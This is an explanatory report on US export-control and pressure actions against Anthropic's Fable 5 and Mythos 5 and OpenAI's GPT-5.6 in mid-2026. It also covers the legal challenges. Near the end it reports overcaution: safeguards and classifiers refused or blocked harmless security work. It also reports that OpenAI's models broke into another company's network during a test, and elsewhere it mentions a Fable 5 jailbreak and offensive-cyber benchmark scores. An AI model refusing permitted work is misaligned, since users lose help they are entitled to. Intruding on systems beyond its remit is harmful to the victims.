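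An Indian citizen with a green card is not a foreign person under the EAR, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports* confirms that the deemed-export rule does not apply to her. Under a separate provision, sending software or technology from one person in the United States to another who is not a foreign person is not an export. This exemption applies only within the United States. If she receives Anthropic's answer in Toronto, or an American citizen receives one in Paris, the answer has gone abroad, and the legal position is the same as for the customer in Berlin.

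If a British engineer on a visa opens and studies the weight files at Anthropic's office, that probably counts as a release of technology to the United Kingdom. If the engineer only runs tests through an internal tool, without seeing the files, there is a stronger argument that nothing was released. BIS was not enforcing its control on weights before June, so the letter created the problem in both cases. Rozenshtein warned that such a control could shut out the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the safeguards. On 26 June, Lutnick removed the requirement for Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5.

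### Why other powers would not have worked better

In one respect, sanctions law fits online services better than export control law does. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the President can restrict dealings in property in which a foreign national has an interest, and the Treasury already bars some "cloud-based services" to Russia. But the act exempts informational materials from those restrictions, and Harvard Law Review notes that Treasury has no direct equivalent of an "is informed" letter. Executive Order 13873, the emergency order on information technology, was designed for imports and requires agencies to identify foreign adversaries, which makes it a poor fit for cutting off customers in London.

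BIS also has a rule that can cover services. Since January 2021 it has restricted certain activities by Americans in connection with foreign military intelligence (Federal Register, 2021). A later BIS notice, the Federal Register's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), explains that this type of control can apply even when the help involves no item subject to the EAR. BIS could therefore try to stop Anthropic from assisting the GRU without proving that online access is an export, but the rule would give it no obvious basis for stopping service to everyone else.

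### Challenging the order in court

Companies usually challenge federal agency decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets a court set aside decisions that are arbitrary or that skip required steps. ECRA exempts most decisions made under it from the APA. A company that thinks BIS ignored evidence, treated it differently from a competitor or should have asked for public comment therefore usually cannot sue under the APA on those grounds.

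It can still argue that Commerce exceeded the powers Congress gave it, or that the order violated the Constitution. On the first claim, courts generally look for proof that an agency plainly crossed a limit in the statute, which is harder to show than that another reading of an unclear word is better. The missing identification process is probably the stronger ground, because section 4817 sets it out in detail. The meaning of "release" is more open to argument, though that issue affected far more people.

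Anthropic could also have argued that the order denied it due process, since it had 90 minutes' warning of the government's demand and no hearing. In the supply chain cases, Judge Rita Lin later accepted a similar argument and the D.C. Circuit rejected one.

Under the First Amendment, users could argue that the order cut them off from information, and Anthropic could argue that it restricted the company's own expression. The government would answer that it was controlling a dangerous capability, regardless of any message. Hoefer writes that the debates after the encryption lawsuits of the 1990s settled that export rules can cover intangible code. A challenger would therefore do better to attack the breadth of the June order than the idea of controlling software. A ban on all foreign use of a general model stops people from drafting letters and studying history as well as from writing exploits.

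Anthropic could also have claimed retaliation, as it did successfully before Lin. That claim would not depend on what "export" means, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's triumphant post after the June order would have been useful evidence of motive. But Hegseth did not issue the June letter, so Anthropic would have had to link his hostility to Lutnick's decision.

#### Legion LegalTech v. United States

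Anthropic negotiated with the government, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June. Legion is an American company whose software drafts and manages legal cases. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company asked the judge to set the order aside and signalled that it would seek an injunction. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) and the Harvard essay describe claims under ECRA, sanctions law and the Administrative Procedure Act. Legion argued that Fable 5 and its outputs are informational materials.

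The government could have objected that Legion was an American company and that Anthropic had chosen to switch the model off for Americans. Legion answered in its complaint that Anthropic had "complied with the government's command under threat of enforcement consequences". Legion also employed developers in Canada, who would have lost access even if Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality.

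Legion argued that no export classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. That alone would not invalidate the letter, because the military-intelligence rule lets BIS require a licence for any item subject to the EAR, even one not on the control list. Legion's stronger argument is that access to the model was not an export of any item.

Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Legion no longer needed an injunction, and the government could ask the court to dismiss the case as moot. Legion could reply that Lutnick had kept the right to bring the controls back. The court appears not to have ruled on whether the letter was lawful, so Commerce's reading of "export" remains untested.

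#### The House letter of 18 June

Four House members, Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, had already asked Lutnick to explain his legal position. They sent him twelve questions on 18 June in a letter that Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

They asked Lutnick to identify every power he was relying on and to say whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public process for emerging technologies. If it had not, they asked on what basis it claimed the authority to bypass that process. They also requested the facts behind the military-intelligence finding, the names of everyone who had prepared the technical evaluations, and the results of any tests of other companies' models against the same standard. They asked who would decide whether to restore access and by what criteria,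 and whether Commerce planned to send similar letters to other developers.

The House members wanted answers by 26 June. On that day Lutnick wrote to Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for selected American organisations. Commerce does not appear to have published a reply to the members.

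## 25 June to 9 July 2026: the White House asks OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6

On 26 June 2026, OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models to only about 20 customers. It would have preferred a wider launch, but the White House had asked it to start small. The same day, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected American organisations. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the general public on 9 July. Officials cited no statute, so OpenAI could lawfully have refused the request. It is less clear whether it could have refused in practice, because most public information about the talks comes from unnamed sources.

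### The talks before the launch

OpenAI had already given the government early access to its previous model, GPT-5.5, Rozen (2026) reported in May in *OpenAI provided GPT-5.5 to US for national security testing, executive said*. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that by 26 June OpenAI had been previewing GPT-5.6 with the government for a month, and that chief executive Sam Altman had discussed it at the White House in early June. Altman visited on 3 June, the day after President Trump signed the executive order on voluntary review. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he wrote on X that the order "gets the balance right".

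The talks therefore started before Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic on 12 June, but nobody has said when officials first asked for limits on the launch. OpenAI had expected that it might have to launch in stages, but not that the government would approve each customer or limit the number to about 20.

The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, led by Sean Cairncross, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had signed the Anthropic letter, spoke to Altman on Wednesday 24 June. Axios' source said Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, citing the technology news site The Information,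 reports that he warned OpenAI not to go ahead until more agencies had signed off. Both accounts could describe the same conversation, but a warning is much closer to an instruction than the wish Axios' source described.

Altman told his staff about the request at a meeting that same Wednesday, and The Information made it public on 25 June. Axios called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The White House had objected in April to Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to more organisations, but Anthropic's partners were already using that model.

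### "Customer by customer"

In a memo to employees on 25 June, Altman wrote that the government was approving access "customer by customer". He said OpenAI had told officials this was not its preferred long-term arrangement. He hoped to launch publicly a couple of weeks later. The memo is known only through The Information's reporting.

OpenAI used milder words in its public announcement of the limited launch, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). It wrote that it was starting with trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which does not imply that the government can reject them. Company executives gave reporters a third description, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. They said OpenAI sent the government a list and got feedback on it, and that they could not share details of how the White House approved the customers.

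The three descriptions do not make clear whether, if an official objected to a customer, OpenAI would have dropped that customer, argued for keeping it or gone ahead anyway. No report mentions a customer the government turned down. OpenAI did not disclose the first customers' names or what kinds of organisation they were, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. These customers got the models through OpenAI's programming interface and its coding tool, Codex. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the models were also available through Amazon's Bedrock platform.

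OpenAI planned to add more companies the following week, including some outside the United States. The request was looser on foreign access than the Anthropic order, which had required a licence for every foreign user.

OpenAI's summary of its understanding with officials is the closest thing to published terms. The company said the government knew of its plans for a broad launch and supported them, unless further testing raised concerns. It did not say what would count as a concern, who would decide or how long the testing could last. The government published no criteria for the model or the customers.

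### The comparison with Mythos

A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and that it would treat other models of that calibre the same way. Gold's source said OpenAI and the administration both considered the model "on par" with Mythos. Neither source said whether "Mythos" meant Mythos Preview, from April, or the stronger Mythos 5, from June.

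OpenAI's results fit Mythos Preview better. The company tested the models on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get from reaching flawed code to running code of its choice on the target. *GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the public launch, reports the scores.

| Model | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 78% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.5% |
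| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 47.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.2% |

This is one benchmark, and OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards, so ordinary users would get less help than the scores suggest. In a separate exercise with the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and the building blocks of an attack but did not build a complete, working attack by itself. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates all three models "High" for cybersecurity risk, one level below "Critical", the top of the company's scale. In *GPT-5.6: The System Card*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read OpenAI's evidence as showing a large improvement that still fell short of Mythos.

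The comparison doesn't explain why the limits covered all three models. Luna, the cheapest, scored well below GPT-5.5, which the public could already use, and also scored lower on two of the other three cybersecurity tests OpenAI published. Officials may have asked for limits on every version, or OpenAI may have preferred to launch all three together. A published threshold would have settled which models needed review, but the National Security Agency had not yet set one under the 2 June order.

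### Testing and the public launch

During the limited launch, Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions, according to a source who spoke to Axios. CAISI could find problems, but someone else would have had to decide whether they justified a longer wait, and no source identifies who.

Altman told CNBC (2026) on the day of the public launch that when government testers found something, OpenAI would either fix it or argue that the behaviour was good. He said the company made "many changes" this way. He called the government's technical ability impressive and named three officials he had enjoyed working with: Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Cairncross. The same three had pressed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, by phone on 12 June.

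Smillie (2026) reports in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* that Altman did not say what the changes were. OpenAI's launch announcement does not identify them either. OpenAI says there that Sol's safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful cyber activity than those of earlier models, but on 26 June, before the last round of testing, it had already described its safeguards as its strongest yet. Nobody outside the talks can tell how much of the improvement came from the government, or whether 13 days of limited access made the public launch safer.

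On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light. OpenAI announced late that night that it would launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday 9 July. A White House official then disputed the term "green light", saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". The official cited the 2 June order and described all testing and meetings as voluntary.

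That accurately describes OpenAI's legal position, but it is hard to reconcile with other events. White House offices asked for limits, Lutnick wanted agencies to approve the model, and Altman told his staff that the government was approving customers. The official may have meant only that the government had no legal power to grant or refuse permission.

### The legal footing of a request

Federal officials need no special statutory power to ask a company for something. They often urge companies to recall products, delay announcements and share information, and the companies may refuse. Neither of the two White House offices could fine OpenAI or forbid the launch.

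The process in the 2 June order was voluntary, so OpenAI had no duty under the order to submit GPT-5.6, wait for test results or accept the government's views on customers.

Even so, the request closely resembled the process in the order, with early government access followed by a launch to trusted partners. OpenAI gave officials about a month of previews, then launched to partners it had discussed with them. It presented the arrangement as a temporary step while the government built the real process. Quartz (2026) argued that a government-curated access list went further than the voluntary framework, though the order does give officials a part in choosing partners. The bigger departure was that officials took part in choosing GPT-5.6's customers without having a threshold, whereas the order expects classified tests against one before early access or a partner launch.

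OpenAI could have refused and launched GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June without breaking any known rule. Lutnick could then have sent the company an "is informed" letter like the one Anthropic received, within hours and without consulting other agencies. Lawyers doubted that export law supported such a letter, but OpenAI would have had to comply or risk prosecution until a court ruled the letter unlawful.

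### When a request becomes coercion

The First Amendment allows officials to persuade a company but not to use threats to suppress speech. Lawyers call such informal pressure "jawboning". The leading case, Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963), concerned a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of publications it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission thanked distributors in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer usually visited soon afterwards. One distributor stopped selling the listed books, and the books' publishers sued.

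The commission could not ban a book or punish anyone, and Rhode Island argued that distributors were free to ignore it. The Supreme Court rejected that argument because people do not lightly ignore veiled threats from public officials. Pressure from a body with no enforcement power can therefore be unconstitutional, as Reason's *The Supreme Court Ruled Against 'Informal Censorship' 6 Decades Ago* (2026) explains. Saying that the two offices had no power over OpenAI would not be a complete defence for the White House.

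In NRA v. Vullo (2024), the National Rifle Association accused New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, of pressing insurers to drop it because it campaigned for gun rights. It alleged that she had told executives at the Lloyd's insurance market that she would go easy on unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. The test is whether an official's conduct, seen in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Judges can consider the official's words and tone, their power over the company, how the company understood the message and whether the official mentioned consequences, but no single factor is decisive.

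Lakier (2026) argues in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* that Vullo should end a long disagreement among lower courts about which kinds of pressure count as coercion. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, she means that courts can no longer use fixed rules under which only certain tactics count. On that reading, an official can coerce a company without stating a threat.

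In Murthy v. Missouri, decided a few weeks after Vullo, two states and five social media users claimed that federal officials had pushed platforms into removing posts about subjects such as COVID-19. The Court held that the plaintiffs had no standing because they had not shown an injury that was linked to the government's conduct and that a court could remedy. The platforms had their own reasons for removing posts and had begun to do so before much of the pressure. The Court did not decide whether officials had coerced anyone.

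### Whether OpenAI was coerced

The best evidence of coercion is what had happened to Anthropic. On 12 June Amodei resisted a voluntary request, and by that evening he had a letter threatening criminal penalties. When Lutnick talked to Altman twelve days later about a model that officials compared with Mythos, Altman already knew what might follow a refusal.

A court would probably want more evidence of coercion than a recent order against another company. Otherwise, any regulator's request would count as coercion if the regulator had just acted against someone else. In both Bantam Books and Vullo, the plaintiffs could point to something the officials had told the businesses they were pressuring. The warning that The Information attributes to Lutnick could provide similar evidence, since he had the power to issue an export order and had just used it. Much would depend on whether he warned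 Altman of consequences or only told him that the tests were unfinished.

OpenAI's account of the episode helps the government. According to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), the company called its cooperation voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's position. Altman praised the officials afterwards, but this is weak evidence of how he felt in June, because a company that expects to bring its next model to the same people has good reason to be polite. OpenAI said it agreed because this was the "strongest path to broader availability", which could describe a sensible bargain or a company that saw no other way to launch.

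OpenAI also had its own reasons for caution. In its June announcement, it said it was phasing the launch partly because benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model. A court following Murthy would ask whether OpenAI would have limited access without the White House's request. OpenAI might well have done so to some extent, but its complaints about the process suggest that it would have allowed more than 20 customers.

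On the public evidence, coercion is plausible but unproven. The wording of the request, any notes of the 24 June conversation and OpenAI's internal discussions about refusing are not public. Nor is it publicly known whether any official mentioned export controls, or whether OpenAI ever served a customer after an objection. After Vullo, a federal court found that officials had unlawfully coerced Facebook and Apple into suppressing protected speech. Techdirt attributed the plaintiffs' easy win largely to the officials' press conferences about what they had done. In OpenAI's case, the White House publicly denied that it had any permission to give.

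### Whether a model launch is speech

A plaintiff who proved a threat would still have to show that officials aimed it at speech. Officials said they worried that people could use GPT-5.6 to break into computers. Nothing in the public record suggests that they disliked an opinion the model or Altman had expressed. The government could compare the request to asking a manufacturer to hold back a dangerous tool.

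The speech argument still has some force. A language model mostly writes text, and its developer decides through training how it should answer. Users have an interest in reading those answers. A limit imposed before launch also resembles a prior restraint, in which the government stops expression before the public can see it. The Court said in Bantam Books that it presumes such restraints to be unconstitutional.

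Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects a model's output. In Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. The free speech group FIRE argues that the First Amendment should cover AI speech. Even if courts agree, the government can more easily justify restricting speech for reasons unrelated to its message, and preventing computer intrusions would probably qualify.

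The claim would be stronger if officials had used the limited launch to change what the model told people about politics. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* (2025) cites two First Amendment experts who thought Vullo would protect companies against official pressure over their chatbots' political answers. OpenAI's many changes to GPT-5.6 were probably about cybersecurity, given the concerns officials stated, but outsiders cannot rule out changes of other kinds unless someone publishes the changes.

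If the launch was not speech, OpenAI could not rely on Bantam Books or Vullo, however heavy the pressure. It could instead argue that officials had imposed a licensing requirement that no statute allowed. That claim would usually require a final agency decision, and the government would say it had only made a request. An informal statement can sometimes count as a final decision. In Anthropic's supply chain case, Judge Rita Lin treated Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's social media post as a final action, but Hegseth had announced a ban that took effect immediately.

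The limit's short duration also made a lawsuit difficult. After 9 July a judge would have had no limit to lift, and in Egbert v. Boule (2022) the Supreme Court had ruled out damages claims against federal officials for First Amendment retaliation. Courts sometimes hear a dispute that has ended if it was too short to litigate and is likely to happen again to the same party. OpenAI might have qualified for this exception, because Altman expected to go through the process again with the next model. But he expected it to go more smoothly and gave no sign of wanting to sue.

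### The order and the request compared

The export order in the table is the letter of 12 June to Anthropic, and its duration runs until Lutnick withdrew the last controls.

| | Export order to Anthropic | Request to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal source | Export Control Reform Act and the military-intelligence rule; lawyers dispute whether they apply | None cited |
| Deciding body | Commerce, after calls from the White House and Treasury | Two White House offices, with Commerce and Treasury in the talks |
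| Written reasons | A letter; reports differ on whether it named a risk | None published |
| Who was affected | Foreign persons on paper; every user in practice | Everyone outside an initial group of about 20 customers |
| Penalty | Criminal and civil penalties | None stated |
| Duration | 18 days | 13 days from the limited launch |
| Way out | A licence, or withdrawal of the order by Commerce | More testing and changes to the model; in law, OpenAI could launch at any time |
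| Court review | Possible on narrow grounds; one customer sued, but no ruling is known | Possible if a plaintiff could prove coercion and a speech claim |
| Public record | The text of the letter, which Bloomberg published four days later | Company announcements, a leaked memo and unnamed sources |

The most important difference for a developer is the penalty. Anthropic had to shut out its own foreign employees and could not risk serving any customer whose nationality was uncertain, while OpenAI could discuss names with officials and plan to add foreign partners. But Anthropic at least had a document it could show to customers or challenge in court. OpenAI had no deadline or condition to hold the government to, which makes it hard to plan a launch or reassure investors. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the situation "hugely bearish" in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech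 allies*, since delays to their best products could lower AI companies' valuations.

The order hurt customers more than the request did, because Anthropic had to withdraw models they were already using, while most of OpenAI's customers only had to wait for GPT-5.6. Some early testers were exceptions. Theo Browne, who runs the chatbot company T3 Chat, complained of having lost access for a time, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), though he did not say why. The request also favoured some customers over others, because about 20 organisations got GPT-5.6 before their competitors and a small company had no published way to apply for early access. The order lasted five days longer than the limits on GPT-5.6 but began two weeks earlier, so Fable 5 was back on sale eight days before the public could use GPT-5.6.

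The public could learn much more from the order than from the request. Lawyers compared Lutnick's letter with the statute, and four members of the House sent him detailed questions about his powers and evidence. They had no equivalent document to examine for GPT-5.6. FIRE has proposed a law that would make federal officials disclose their communications with services such as chatbots about moderating content. Such a law might have revealed any government request to change the model's answers. It might not cover a request to limit the number of customers, because that is not obviously content moderation.

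## Whether divided authority made the decisions ad hoc

Divided authority only partly explains the June 2026 decisions that critics called ad hoc. Anthropic received an export order and OpenAI received a request, for models that officials put in the same class. Some critics blamed the number of federal bodies involved, and several bodies did compete for control of AI policy. But the same few officials dealt with both companies, and a single agency without a published test could have done most of what the critics objected to.

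### The argument and its supporters

The argument that circulated in June and July has four premises, though few writers stated all of them:

1. Several federal bodies can restrict a frontier model or put pressure on its developer.
2. No law gives the decision to one of them or sets a test for it.
3. Comparable models therefore meet different treatment, depending on which body acts.
4. Developers, customers and allied governments cannot plan around decisions they have no way to predict.

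Gold came closest to the full argument, reporting that companies were unsure who was in charge and that the request came from the White House and the order from Commerce. The same article quoted Brad Carson, a former congressman who heads Public First, a political fundraising group that supports AI safety rules. He called the handling of Fable 5 "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless", but none of these complaints is about the number of agencies. Carson accepted that the government should be able to recall a dangerous model, provided it does so openly and fairly.

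Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought Commerce had a plausible legal framework but called its letter "standardless". Rozenshtein wrote that Congress will have to supply standards and a defined process if Washington wants to switch frontier models on and off. In May, before either case, Frazier and Rozenshtein had argued that stability would have to come from Congress, because White House policy depended on whom the President had spoken to last. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* also called for a more stable regulatory system, citing the administration's swing from deregulation to shutting down a model already on sale.

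Some critics wanted a licensing law but objected to the administration's form of licensing. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that licensing might be necessary, but that the administration had created an arbitrary form of it that took effect after launch. On 3 August, five Democratic members of the U.S. Senate (2026) asked for a statute governing how the government evaluates frontier models.

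The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also complained about the missing criteria and notice, but it wanted fewer controls. It objected to mandatory preclearance itself and doubted that export control can work on an online service, which has no serial numbers to track or warehouse to inspect. A licensing statute could satisfy Carson and Transformer, but R Street would probably still oppose it, even if the rules were clearer.

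### Rivalry inside the administration

Federal bodies were competing over AI before June. In May, Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) described a dispute over whether Commerce or the national security agencies should test advanced models. That month CAISI, Commerce's testing centre, announced new agreements with developers, then took the announcement down within days. Gold, in *‘It feels like early COVID’*, later reported that the White House had asked for its removal because it would conflict with the planned executive order. The White House also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and kept it out of interagency meetings.

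Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross were also in a dispute, which Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) called a "turf clash" in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy*. The dispute had deepened by 18 June. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Cairncross thought Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. A White House spokesperson said Bessent and Cairncross were working closely together.

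It is harder to show that this rivalry shaped the two decisions. Commerce sent its 12 June letter without interagency review, so other agencies had no formal chance to delay or change it. In the days before the letter, Commerce staff reportedly cleared Fable 5. If that is right, the department contradicted itself, and merging agencies would not have prevented it.

Divided authority mattered more when Anthropic tried to get the order lifted. Officials had described different conditions for lifting it, and a US official told Axios that the heads of various agencies approved the company's changes one by one. Another source said Washington had brought in far more agencies than a single technical problem would normally require. OpenAI faced a similar problem. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted all the relevant parts of the government to approve GPT-5.6, but there was no published list of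 them. OpenAI also could not see the talks with Anthropic, so it could not learn from them what officials would accept.

The decisions may also have been improvised because the agencies are weak. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reports that CAISI has roughly 30 staff and an operating budget of $15 million, and that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates the agency needs $84 million a year to do the work President Trump's AI plan gives it. The Brennan Center reports that the cybersecurity agency CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. Giving either agency sole authority would not fix its shortage of engineers.

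The second premise is better supported. No statute set a test for launching a model. The military-intelligence rule that Lutnick cited applies when there is an "unacceptable risk" of diversion to certain foreign services, but it does not specify how severe a jailbreak must be before the government may act.

### How similar the models and risks were

R Street and Rozenshtein both cited OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as evidence of unequal treatment. The government left GPT-5.5 on the market even though Anthropic had found that it could identify the same flaws as Fable 5. OpenAI's own tests of how far a model can take an attack weaken the comparison, because GPT-5.5 scored well below Mythos 5. A jailbreak that works on both could give an attacker more help from the stronger model, even if Amazon's researchers had obtained only routine work from it.

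GPT-5.6 is a fairer comparison because its strongest version, Sol, came close to the Mythos models on the same test. A source told Axios that staged access was "what's happening with models of that caliber". If that was the policy, officials applied the same general standard to both companies.

The risks still differed in three ways. Fable 5 was already on sale and GPT-5.6 was not, so people could exploit any weakness in Fable 5 immediately. Officials had a specific report of a jailbreak in Fable 5, and no comparable report about GPT-5.6 is public. They also suspected that a Chinese-linked organisation had obtained an earlier Mythos model. Each of these differences could justify faster action against Anthropic, but none explains why the order covered Britain and Japan.

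The government also treated Anthropic and OpenAI more alike over time. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* points out that on 26 June both companies had a strong model available only to organisations the government had approved. Anthropic had roughly 100 approved organisations and OpenAI had about 20. By 9 July the public could use both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

### Why one company got an order and the other a request

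Lutnick, Bessent and Cairncross dealt with both companies, so mostly the same people were in charge of the two cases. This is evidence against the idea that the cases differed because of which agency happened to act. A US official said Lutnick called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the order at Trump's direction. The White House may therefore have directed both cases, asking first and using Commerce's legal powers when a company resisted.

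The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* takes this view but draws a different conclusion from the fragmentation argument. The left-leaning think tank fears that one president has too much control over launches. It imagines a government secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election while refusing access to the Democratic National Committee.

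A well-coordinated White House would probably not have given Anthropic conflicting conditions or let Bessent and Cairncross feud through the press. But poor coordination does not rule out the White House as the common source of both decisions.

The companies' answers explain more of the difference. Officials started with a request in both cases. OpenAI agreed and received no order, while Anthropic kept its models running and received an order the same day. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's initial position was to do nothing. A source close to the company denied that it had refused to resolve the problem. Officials also complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the 2 June executive order, but on 12 June the agencies had not yet built the voluntary process for companies to follow.

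The request to Anthropic was also much more demanding than the one to OpenAI. After weeks of discussion, officials asked Altman to limit the initial release of a model that had no customers yet. They asked Amodei to withdraw two models from sale within 90 minutes. OpenAI might have refused that too. Anthropic had complied with an easier request a few weeks earlier, when it cut off a telecommunications company's access to Mythos.

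The evidence is mixed on whether earlier disputes with Anthropic influenced the June order. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly linked the order to his department's fight with the company, and the Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 launched. The NSA's distrust seems to have come from the dispute over Mythos customers rather than the Pentagon contract. But Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles had spent the spring repairing relations with Anthropic, and a White House official told Axios that the Pentagon fight was "completely unrelated" to the order.

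In *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz took the request to OpenAI as a sign that the policy was not mainly an attempt to cripple Anthropic. That is a reasonable inference about why officials wanted limits at all. The request is weaker evidence of why Anthropic faced the harsher measure, because officials who distrusted the company may have given it less time and less benefit of the doubt.

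On the public evidence, the most likely explanation is that Anthropic resisted a much more demanding request from officials who already distrusted it. Which agency was involved explains the least. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the dispute might come down to an attitude fix, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". Developers cannot write a compliance plan for a standard based on how officials feel, whichever agency is in charge.

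### What the uncertainty cost

Some of the disruption came from the restrictions themselves and would also have occurred under a clear law that allowed them. Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 days, and the public waited 13 days for GPT-5.6. The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* says rivals could pursue OpenAI's business customers during the wait. Neither model's developer has published an estimate of lost sales.

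A harm supports the fourth premise only if it comes from people not knowing what the government will do next. Most of the evidence for such harms is statements and predictions. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both companies, told Axios that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that the research firm Gartner told its clients that government intervention was now an operational risk for anyone buying AI. Gartner called the June order the first time a government had blocked a model that customers were already using.

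There is little evidence that customers left. Legion LegalTech, the company that sued over the order, told the court that losing Fable 5 was eroding its viability, but it had an interest in saying so. Axios reported a surge in the use of Chinese open models on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, and attributed it to companies trying to cut costs. The senators wrote that the share price of a Chinese AI lab under US trade restrictions had roughly doubled after 12 June. This suggests that investors expected the lab to gain customers, though other news could also have raised the price.

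Defenders lost access to tools because of the order. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). IAPP reports that security experts who signed the open letter against the order argued that the order took the best tools from defenders while Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. Nobody has published evidence that an attack succeeded during those 18 days because a defender lacked access to Mythos or Fable.

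Another of the senators' examples fits their argument badly. When OpenAI's models broke into another company's network during a test in July, the victim had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American developers' safeguards made their models refuse to help. The senators suggested that developers may be overcorrecting because they fear the government, but offered no evidence, and Anthropic's classifiers were already blocking harmless security work before the June order.

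Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited Mythos and Fable as an example of what can happen to countries that rely too heavily on certain models. The order came a week after the president directed national security agencies, in a memorandum, to make sure no supplier could cut off AI systems they depended on. Just Security pointed out that Washington then made Anthropic cut off its allies in the way the memorandum was meant to prevent at home.

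The European Union launched its programme to reduce dependence on American technology before the 12 June order, so the order may have strengthened that policy but did not cause it. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that Chinese models would be an attractive backup for some uses. He also thought no other country was close enough in data centres or chips to make the administration reconsider.

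The order also undercut the administration's programme to sell American AI abroad. Dean Ball, a former Trump AI adviser, told Axios that the order showed the thinking behind the programme no longer mattered to decision-makers (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). Applications to the programme were due on 30 June, the day Lutnick lifted the last controls. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, thought the benefits of joining remained and that the order might be a one-off, but he advised companies to plan for part of their technology suddenly becoming unavailable.

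### Discretion and the objection to any intervention

Some people in Washington defended the lack of fixed rules to Gold, saying that AI changes so fast that a regulatory regime could soon be out of date. Administration officials also think it is right for several bodies to share the work, since AI touches many industries. Events in the spring of 2026 give the argument about speed some support. GPT-5.5 completed the British simulated network attack about a month after Mythos Preview did, so a list of dangerous models written in April would have needed changing within weeks. Public benchmarks have a different weakness, because developers may train models to get around them, as the entrepreneur Siméon Campos warned.

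These are good reasons to let officials revise a threshold quickly or keep some of the tests secret, but they do not require secrecy about who decides, how long a decision may take or how a company can respond. Lutnick could have used his own judgement about the danger of Fable 5 and still given Anthropic written reasons.

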